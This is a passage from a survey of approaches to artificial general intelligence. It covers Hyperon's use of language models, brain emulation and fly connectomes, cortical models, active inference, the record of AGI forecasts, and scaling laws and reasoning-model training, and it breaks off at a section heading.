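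### Language models as components

Hyperon's designers now expect the system to include large language models. They can wrap a neural network so that a MeTTa program queries it just as it queries the Atomspace. Grace, an eldercare robot, was already using an early version of this combination in 2023. Language models and other neural networks handled much of its conversation, while the old OpenCog handled aspects of meaning and memory.

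Potapov argues that connecting such systems by exchanging text is not enough. If someone asks a language model to play chess, it will at best call a specialised program such as DeepMind's MuZero. If the person then wants a checkmate with the rook, the language model cannot pass on the request, because MuZero does not accept instructions about style and the language model does not track the position on the board. The two systems need a shared representation of the game, which the Atomspace is meant to provide.

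The example is a good argument for shared representations in general, but a weaker one for the Atomspace in particular, because a single network might learn a shared representation by itself. Potapov thought in 2023 that this would take far more computing power and data than were available, if it could work at all. Goertzel and colleagues also considered multi-step reasoning a serious weakness of language models and expected Hyperon to make up for it. Language models have since become much better at such reasoning, so PLN now has to offer something they still lack, such as reasoning in which a person can check every step.

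Adding language models also changes the original hypothesis. OpenCog's first language system relied on a hand-built grammar, and its designers now call the networks behind language models a highly effective way of doing the same job. Those networks date from 2017, several years after the design was complete on paper. The designers can say that they always meant the framework to accept new methods. But if any component can be replaced by a better one invented later, they are defending the architecture and no longer claiming that its components are already known.

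Goertzel has moved in that direction. In the AGI Society's announcement of May 2026, he said that "research advances are still required" for full human-level AGI and that major breakthroughs might come soon. He may mean advances in carrying out designs like his own. If he means new ideas, the best-known advocate of assembling AGI from known components no longer thinks those components are enough.

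## Can general intelligence be copied from the brain?

A human brain contains every component that general intelligence needs, already working together. Someone who could copy it would not have to identify those components or understand how they work together. For anyone who accepts that the brain is a purely physical system, its existence also shows that general intelligence is possible, though not how much of the brain's detail a copy must include.

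Researchers are trying to copy it at three levels:

- Whole brain emulation copies one particular brain, neuron by neuron, and runs the copy as software.
- Cortical models copy the typical circuits of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain, without reproducing any individual's.
- Predictive coding and active inference copy a principle that, according to their supporters, explains what those circuits do.

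Emulation needs the most data and the least theory, and active inference the reverse.

### What an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the standard account of emulation, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs. An emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

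The central hypothesis is that people can emulate a brain on a computer without understanding all of it. The builders need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes over time. If rhythmic activity across many neurons turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce it even if the builders don't know about it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the builders need some theory to decide which data are relevant.

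The work has three steps:

1. Scanning: technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
2. Reconstruction: software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People then correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
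3. Simulation: a computer repeatedly updates the state of every neuron and synapse, ideally with a simulated body attached so that the model can act and sense the results.

Researchers also need recordings from living brains to set the model values that they cannot get from a dead brain and to check the finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

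### From the fly to the human brain

The largest complete connectome belongs to a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections in its brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, another team had published a complete connectome of a female's brain and nerve cord in June 2026, with about 160,000 neurons.

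| Nervous system | Neurons | State of the wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete |
| Zebrafish larva (brain) | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000 | Complete for both sexes |
| Mouse (brain) | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human (brain) | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

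A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing each neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Even if the best recent compression, up to 128-fold, worked on all of them, at least 16 million terabytes would remain.

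Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for simple models of neurons. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto one reprogrammable chip. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics chip can already calculate fast enough to simulate a mouse brain. But the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest such chip they cite holds 288 gigabytes.

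### What the fly models can do

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong or fast they are, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled a fly's brain without this information in 2024. They gave every neuron in the model identical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. This crude model still correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

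That result is good evidence that wiring alone determines much of what a fly's brain does, but the same may not be true of people. Mineault points out that brains are very similar from one fly to another and their wiring drives their function, whereas much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attached a model of this kind to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's figures of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and its plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that the brain model only sends instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left". A ready-made controller moves the legs, a job that about 15,000 nerve-cord neurons do in a real fly.

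In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, acknowledges in reply that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon Systems' *Embodied brain emulation* (2026) also calls it a work in progress.

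Shuffling the connections and running the system again can test Turaga's objection. If the shuffled fly walks just as well, the wiring contributes nothing to the walking. Many popular demonstrations would probably fail this test. Mineault reports that a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber was trained on one track, makes little use of what it sees, and cannot play other tracks.

Other researchers are trying to get more of the behaviour from the wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the controller. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour without any training, so training cannot explain it.

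### Which details matter?

The main objection to emulation is that nobody knows how much detail it requires. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that above some size, a system's behaviour no longer depends on exactly what its smaller parts do. Physicists can predict a laser's output without following every atom, but they cannot predict turbulence in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

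They list eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. Most workshop participants guessed that the right level lay between networks of spiking neurons and concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question unresolved. Most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave.

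A faithful emulation must also be able to learn, so it needs the rules by which synapses change as well as their current state. A connectome records the brain at the moment of death, and a model with fixed connections could not form lasting memories by changing them. Such a model would not meet Wang and Goertzel's definition of AGI, which requires the potential to solve new problems given experience.

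Supporters reply that experiments can settle these questions. Researchers can record the activity of a small animal's brain, then map the same brain and build a model from the map. They can then add biological details to the model one at a time and see which ones improve its predictions of the recorded activity. Januszewski and Jain's group has released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a zebrafish larva. Few other proposals for AGI have such a clear way to find out what is missing.

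The reply is weaker for large brains. Researchers can take as long as they like to scan dead tissue, but they do not expect to record every neuron in a living mammal. They would therefore have to infer how human neurons behave from their structure, using rules learned from fish and flies.

Emulation has a following in the AGI community. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences chose it as an approach that might contribute most, while none of the most-cited AI authors did. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Whole brain emulation* lists a 2013 assessment of its prospects from the AGI community's journal. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to emulation's direct objectives.

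### Hierarchical Temporal Memory

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, thinks most of this detail is unnecessary. The neocortex has a similar layered structure whether it handles sight, touch or language, so he proposed that it runs much the same algorithm everywhere, and that anyone who worked out the algorithm could build an intelligent machine without copying a particular brain. His company, Numenta, developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) on this basis. Wang quotes the project's view that the neocortex is "a memory system" rather than a computing system and has virtually no knowledge at birth.

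HTM represents each input by switching on a small fraction of its units. In a typical version, 40 of 2,048 columns of cells are active at a time. This allows

$$\binom{2048}{40}\approx 2.4\times 10^{84}$$

different patterns. Two random patterns share fewer than one active column on average, and the chance that they share 20 or more is below one in $10^{25}$. HTM can therefore recognise a pattern even when noise has destroyed half of it, with almost no risk of confusing it with an unrelated one.

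Each column contains several cells that respond to the same input, and the preceding inputs determine which of them fires. Suppose HTM has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them. The cells that fire for C after A and B prime the cells for D, while those that fire after X and B prime the cells for Y. If an input arrives and none of its cells are primed, every cell in its columns fires, which marks the input as unexpected. HTM then strengthens the connections between cells that were active one after the other, so it can keep learning while it runs.

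Numenta tested this on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which measures how well programs spot unusual events in data such as server loads and taxi demand. A program that reports nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. HTM scored about 70, while a simple statistical method scored about 40. This is a respectable result on a useful task, but Numenta designed the benchmark, and a rival program came within a point of HTM.

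### The Thousand Brains theory

HTM's original hierarchy followed the usual picture of the cortex, in which lower regions detect simple features and higher ones recognise whole objects. In his 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins proposed instead that each of roughly 150,000 cortical columns learns models of complete objects. A column learns through movement, storing what it senses at each location on an object.

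If you reach into a dark cupboard, one fingertip might feel something that could be part of a cup, a bowl or a jar, while another feels something that could be part of a cup or a kettle. The columns for the two fingers exchange their lists of candidates, and only the cup is on both. With a single finger, you would have to feel around the object until you had ruled out the alternatives.

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is building an open-source system called Monty based on this theory. Its developers test Monty on 77 simulated household objects.

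The main objection to both systems is that neither has come close to ordinary deep learning on language or on large collections of photographs. Supporters reply that deep networks need enormous amounts of data and tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, while HTM and Monty learn continuously from few examples. HTM and Monty do have these advantages, but so far only on small problems. Numenta later used its work on sparse activity to make conventional deep networks run faster.

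### Predictive coding and active inference

Friston's theory copies even less of the brain's anatomy. In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lower layer sends back only the error. Active inference adds that an agent can reduce the error by acting on the world until its predictions come true.

The quantity that the agent reduces is called variational free energy:

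$$F=\underbrace{-\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprise}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]}_{\text{error in beliefs}}$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $s$ is the hidden state of the world, $p$ is the agent's model of the world, and $q(s)$ is its belief about the hidden state. The first term, surprise, is large when the model makes the observation improbable. The second term measures how far the agent's belief is from the best one the model allows, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, so an agent that reduces its free energy lowers the upper limit on its surprise.

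Consider a heating controller that expects a room to be at 22°C, while its thermometer reads $o$. If it trusts its expectation and its thermometer equally, and its estimate of the temperature is $\mu$, then apart from a constant

$$F=\tfrac12(o-\mu)^2+\tfrac12(\mu-22)^2.$$

The thermometer reads 18. The controller can lower $F$ in three ways:

- Perception: it changes its estimate. The best compromise is $\mu=20$, which gives $F=2+2=4$.
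- Action: it turns on the heating until the thermometer reads 22. With $\mu=22$, $F$ falls to 0.
- Learning: if the heating is broken and the room stays at 18, it slowly lowers its expectation from 22 to 18, which also brings $F$ to 0.

The agent has no separate reward, because its goal is one of its expectations. The controller can remove the error between the expected and measured temperatures by acting or by learning, but only acting warms the room. The designers have to make the expectation resistant enough to change that the controller turns on the heating instead of learning to expect a cold room.

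A well-known objection is that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston's supporters reply that an animal expects to be fed, so starving in the dark would surprise it. They also have agents choose plans by *expected* free energy, which favors actions likely to resolve uncertainty. This answers the objection, but designers must then give the agent the right expectations, much as designers of other agents must supply the right rewards.

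The AGI Society gave both ideas their own sessions at AGI-26. The practical objection to them, as to cortical models, is that they perform worse than deep learning. Deep networks normally learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals from the output back through every layer. Predictive coding networks can match networks trained this way on small image tasks, but they have tended to fall behind as layers are added. In 2025 a method called μPC trained predictive coding networks of more than 100 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Networks trained by backpropagation had reached that depth a decade earlier, on much harder image tasks.

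Active inference had a better result the same year. Friston and colleagues at the company VERSES presented AXIOM, which learns to play simple video games by modelling the objects on the screen and how they move and collide. They gave it 10,000 steps of experience in each of ten games, and reported that it did at least as well as two strong deep learning systems while using far fewer parameters. But they had designed the games themselves, and AXIOM assumes from the start that the world consists of distinct objects, which suits such games well but would help much less with a page of text.

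## How accurate have the community's forecasts been?

None of these programmes has produced a human-level machine. For more than twenty years, people in the community have been predicting when one will arrive, and some of those dates have passed. They usually gave reasons, so readers can check both the dates and the reasoning against what happened.

### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI conference in Washington (AGI-09) in March 2009. Eleven were in academia, including six PhD students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The researchers asked them when AI would reach four milestones: doing as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level.

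AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median 50% dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Individuals disagreed strongly about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine in the test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another expected machines to pass the third-grade exam first, through better language processing that would not make them as intelligent as a child.

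Most respondents favoured integrative designs, which combine several techniques, over any single technique. They also doubted that money would help much, and their forecast dates moved by only a few years when they were asked to imagine $100 billion a year of funding. A typo changed the sum to $1 billion on some forms. Many thought that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several advised spreading modest sums over many approaches.

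The researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. Four respondents put the probability above 60% for all three builders. Only four gave every builder the same probability, and the rest disagreed about which was the most dangerous. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the study, nevertheless concludes that people should take the prospect of near-term human-level AI seriously.

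Two years later Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed a two-question survey to people who had attended AGI-11. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that they received 60 responses; the conference had more than 200 registrations. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% agreed that it would be good for humankind.

### The survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the more useful one because they asked the AGI community and other experts the same questions. They invited about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They heard from 72 of the 111 participants in AGI-12 and a companion meeting on AGI's risks, both held in Oxford in December 2012, and from 29 of the 100 most-cited living AI authors. The other replies came from participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and members of the Greek AI association.

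They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how soon a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions and how things would turn out for humanity in the long run.

| | AGI conferences | Most-cited authors | All four groups |
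|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2022 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2065 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Extremely good outcome (mean) | 28% | 20% | 24% |
| Extremely bad outcome (mean) | 24% | 8% | 18% |

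The ten-year gap over HLMI is smaller than it looks. Answers within each group varied widely, and the *mean* 50% dates were almost identical, 2073 for the AGI conferences and 2072 for the most-cited authors, because a few very late answers pulled both up. The two groups differed much more about what would follow. AGI researchers gave the two extreme outcomes a combined 52%, compared with 28% among the most-cited authors, so they were both more hopeful and more worried. Their worry is compatible with the 85% at AGI-11, because respondents there could answer only true or false, and someone who thinks a good outcome somewhat more likely than a bad one has to tick "true".

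Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and allowed several choices. Across all groups, 47.9% chose cognitive science, while integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience got 42.0% each. Next were artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). Logic-based systems got 21.3%, and algorithmic complexity theory, the mathematics behind AIXI, got 20.7%. Neural networks, hardware and data, the ingredients of today's language models, therefore had considerable support in 2012 but were not the top choices. AGI researchers answered much like the other groups, except that they favoured whole brain emulation more.

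### Did a machine pass the Turing test in 2025?

The Turing test is the AGI-09 milestone with the most direct evidence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 students and online workers play Turing's original version of the game, in which an interrogator chats with a person and a machine at once and then says which is the person. The conversations lasted up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and in 36% without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, so they were not just guessing.

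The result is solid, but only for the kind of short conversation tested. The typical game had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona helped partly because a convincing human has to be ignorant of many things; the AGI-09 respondent had made a similar point about hiding superior abilities.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that a perfect imitator should score 50%, since nobody could then tell it from a person. An interrogator who reversed every guess would have caught GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. The length of the game also matters. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin ran a three-player game with no time limit. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and only one mistook the machine for the human. But that machine was the older GPT-4, so it is unclear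 how much of the difference from GPT-4.5's result came from the extra time and how much from the model.

At least some of the AGI-09 respondents had a harder test in mind. AI Impacts notes that when participants asked which version the question meant, the researchers steered them towards a one-hour test, because a chatbot might game a five-minute one. The 2025 result is close to the case the researchers wanted to exclude. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, and one might pass the longer test, but somebody would have to run it with interrogators who know what to try.

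If the five-minute game did count, the milestone came fifteen years before the median 50% date of 2040. That would not refute the forecast, because a straight line between the 10% date of 2020 and the 50% date of 2040 gives about a 20% chance by 2025, and events with a 20% chance happen often.

AI reached the third-grade milestone well before 2030, since language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. The Nobel milestone is still open. Two of the makers of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 chemistry prize, but AlphaFold is a narrow system and people chose the problem.

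### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg made the community's best-known forecast and explained his reasoning in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

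He gave three main reasons:

- The fastest supercomputers would reach about $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030.
- Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, which told designers that this was a workable part of an AGI.
- Within ten years, deep belief networks or similar methods would produce models good enough to do the job of the cortex.

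The first hardware forecast was nearly right. The fastest machine of 2020 reached a little under half of $10^{18}$, and another passed that mark in 2022. The second forecast looks doubtful, because the 2025 record of about $1.8\times 10^{18}$ would have to grow more than fiftyfold. He was right about learned, layered networks, though most of the kinds he listed fell out of use.

In December 2011 he added a nearer forecast, an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. The forecast was wrong about the timing. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned versions of the separate abilities, but had not combined them in one. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that chatted, captioned pictures, played video games and moved a robot arm, came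 in 2022 and still lacked hearing.

Shane Legg's main forecast cannot be judged yet, though the year he considered most likely has passed. According to TIME, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 in a 2011 interview. In that interview he also gave a 90% chance by 2050, so he had become much less certain than in 2009, when he gave only a few per cent to dates after 2036. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives 50% by 2028, now for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

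A machine that does what most people can do is a fair reading of "roughly human level", though critics could say that adding the word "minimal" makes the forecast easier to meet. Legg's test for such a machine is also severe, because teams with full access to the system would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

### Goertzel's forecasts

Ben Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence begins to advance faster than people can follow. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that in a later talk he said seven years were left, and that the ten years had applied only "if we really tried". 2016 passed without a singularity. According to an article about him, *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, his explanation is that humanity did not try.

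Nobody can rerun the decade to test that claim, but his colleagues' answers count against it. The AGI-09 respondents thought even $100 billion a year would bring AGI only a few years sooner.

Goertzel did better at predicting the field's prospects, since the revival he forecast in 2007 came on time. It is too early to judge his later dates for human-level AI and superintelligence. In March 2024, *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024) reported his view that superintelligence might arrive within five years. The same year, TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad* gave his estimate for human-level AI as three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. In January 2026 he called a breakthrough to human-level AGI that year possible but not probable, and gave 2027–28 as his best guess. Müller and Bostrom remark that AI forecasts tend to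 cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Goertzel's dates are much nearer, so it will soon be possible to check them.

The other eight predictions in that article run to the end of 2026:

- assistants with long-term memory
- AI art with genuine novelty
- reliable reasoning about business data
- contributions to famous unsolved problems in mathematics
- long animated films joined from short clips
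- agents that help to govern organisations
- robots that can find their way around homes and do simple tasks
- better speech translation for languages with little presence online

Most of these predictions will be hard to score even in January, because "genuine novelty" and "real progress" have no threshold. Some described things that already existed. Goertzel wrote that ChatGPT had no memory of last week's conversation, but OpenAI had let it draw on past chats since 2025. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had also improved on a decades-old result in matrix multiplication before he predicted that AI would contribute to old mathematical problems. He was much bolder in suggesting progress on a Clay Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful with a million-dollar reward. Specialists will need time to check any such claim.

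### Who answered, and what they were asked

With 21 respondents, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way even if the sample were random, which it was not. People who doubt that AGI is possible rarely attend a conference on building it. Goertzel helped run both the AGI-09 and AGI-11 surveys, and the AGI-09 answers were not anonymous, so respondents were giving a leading advocate of AGI their opinions of his project. Legg acknowledged a similar sampling problem in the comments under his 2009 post, where Carl Shulman, who writes on the risks of AI, asked why other experts disagreed if Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg replied that the few people he had asked gave similar dates, and that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

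Müller and Bostrom's comparison group has its own bias. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the non-respondents, who were the majority, were more sceptical.

Later surveys of mainstream researchers are much larger. Even after capable language models arrived, typical experts gave later dates than the AGI conferences had given in 2012. In a 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers gave a median 50% date of 2047, while a 2022 survey had given 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from forecasters with strong records, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

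The 2023 researchers and the 2026 panel were also asked about a more capable machine than HLMI, which had to match a typical human in most professions. The 2023 question was about unaided machines that outperform people at every task, and the 2026 panel's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. When the 2023 researchers considered the full automation of every occupation, their median date for a 50% chance was 2116. The AGI-11 respondents each used their own definition, so in 2030 nobody will be able to say exactly how many of the optimistic half were right.

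### Does a correct date support the forecaster's theory?

A forecast can get the date right for the wrong reason. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in 2028 because computers will be fast enough by then, and another expects it because her logic engine will be finished. If a giant neural network achieves AGI that year, the first researcher arguably understood what was happening, while the second was lucky. Hutter's arcade-game forecast likewise came true through an algorithm that owed little to his theory.

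By this standard, the AGI-09 group was less accurate about methods than about dates. The group preferred integrative designs and many modest grants, but the language models of the 2020s came from very large investments in one family of neural networks. Some of those models now work inside larger systems with search, memory and tools, which partly supports the integrative view, though the big gains in ability came before that.

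Legg has the strongest claim to an accurate forecast. He expected progress to come from learned networks, reinforcement learning and fast computers, and all three were central to it. He was less accurate in thinking that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was finding the right algorithms, since much of the later progress came from training with far more computation. As a co-founder of DeepMind, he also helped bring about the progress he had forecast.

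Goertzel's forecast is clearly testable because he gives a method as well as a date. He expects the AGI breakthrough to come in 2027–28 from something other than continued scaling of language models, such as Hyperon or the world models that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing. If scaling alone produces AGI in 2028, he will have been wrong about the method even though he was right about the date.

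## Do large language models show that current methods suffice?

By the 2020s the most serious attempt to reach AGI with known methods was taking place outside the AGI community, at the frontier laboratories. They had adopted the community's goal largely through Legg. He wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Hutter, then moved to a neuroscience unit at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference in San Francisco, about combining neuroscience with machine learning as a new approach to AGI. He, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind the same year.

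Legg put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Kahn calls DeepMind the first company to make AGI a business goal. That overlooks Goertzel's companies, but unlike them, DeepMind raised enough money for a large research staff. Its founders, who also had a plan for making AGI safe, sold it to Google in 2014.

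OpenAI followed in 2015. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn also cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very good stock-trading program might meet that condition without being able to do anything else.

The claim that current methods suffice changed along with the definition of AGI. Researchers in the AGI community had mostly made it about their own designs. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Its president, Greg Brockman, went further in a 2026 interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Asked how far text models could go, he said that the question was settled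 and that "it is going to go to AGI". The laboratories based their confidence largely on scaling.

### What the scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors fell along a smooth curve. They measured error as loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. If a developer divides the available computation $C$ well between the size of the network and the amount of training, the loss is roughly

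$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$, a fall of 11%. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which means that it typically gives the correct next word a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Ten times the computation would lower the loss to 1.78 and raise that probability to about 17%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

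DeepMind researchers revised the formula in 2022, adding a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

These laws gave companies a good reason to spend money by letting them estimate what a large training run would achieve before paying for it. But the formula predicts loss, not ability. It gives no value of $L$ at which a model becomes able to run a company or make a scientific discovery, and it cannot show that any such value exists. The scaling laws therefore support a prediction that the next model will be better at predicting text, but predicting AGI requires a further assumption.

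In February 2025 Gary Marcus argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to lead to AGI. He estimated that the industry had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise that it would. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, and the results supported his point. GPT-4.5 scored about 37% on a hard mathematics competition for school students, while the much cheaper o3-mini scored 87%. OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason before answering, so the laboratories had already found a method that worked better than scaling up text prediction alone.

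### Training models to reason and use tools

OpenAI had introduced the first of its reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of a similar method in January 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. The developers give the model a problem with an answer that a program can check.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with a long series of intermediate steps.
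3. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training software changes the network so that it becomes more likely to produce the steps in the successful attempts and less likely to produce those in the others.

The size of the change depends on how an attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each success gets $+1.73$ and each failure $-0.58$. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it follows training on text instead of replacing it. DeepSeek applied it to a model with no special training in reasoning and raised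 the model's score on a competition like the one above from 15.6% to 71%.

Developers can train tool use in the same way. The model writes a command to search the web or run a program, other software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If the task succeeds, the training reinforces both the commands and the reasoning.

Whether this still counts as "current methods" depends on what someone claimed beforehand. Anyone who said in 2020 that bigger text predictors would be enough was wrong about how the next advances would come, and calling reinforcement learning another kind of scaling does not change that. The claim that the necessary methods were already in the literature is easier to defend. Neural networks were learning by backpropagation in the 1980s, the basic rule for reinforcing successful choices dates from 1992, and the network design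 behind language models dates from 2017. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its current flagship, attributes the model to years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all of them familiar.

That supports the claim that current methods suffice, with two limits. OpenAI does not publish the full design of its leading models, so outsiders cannot check whether Astra also contains a new idea. Also, as with computer vision in 2012, people could say which old methods mattered only after someone had made them work at a large scale.

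### Astra and ARC-AGI-3

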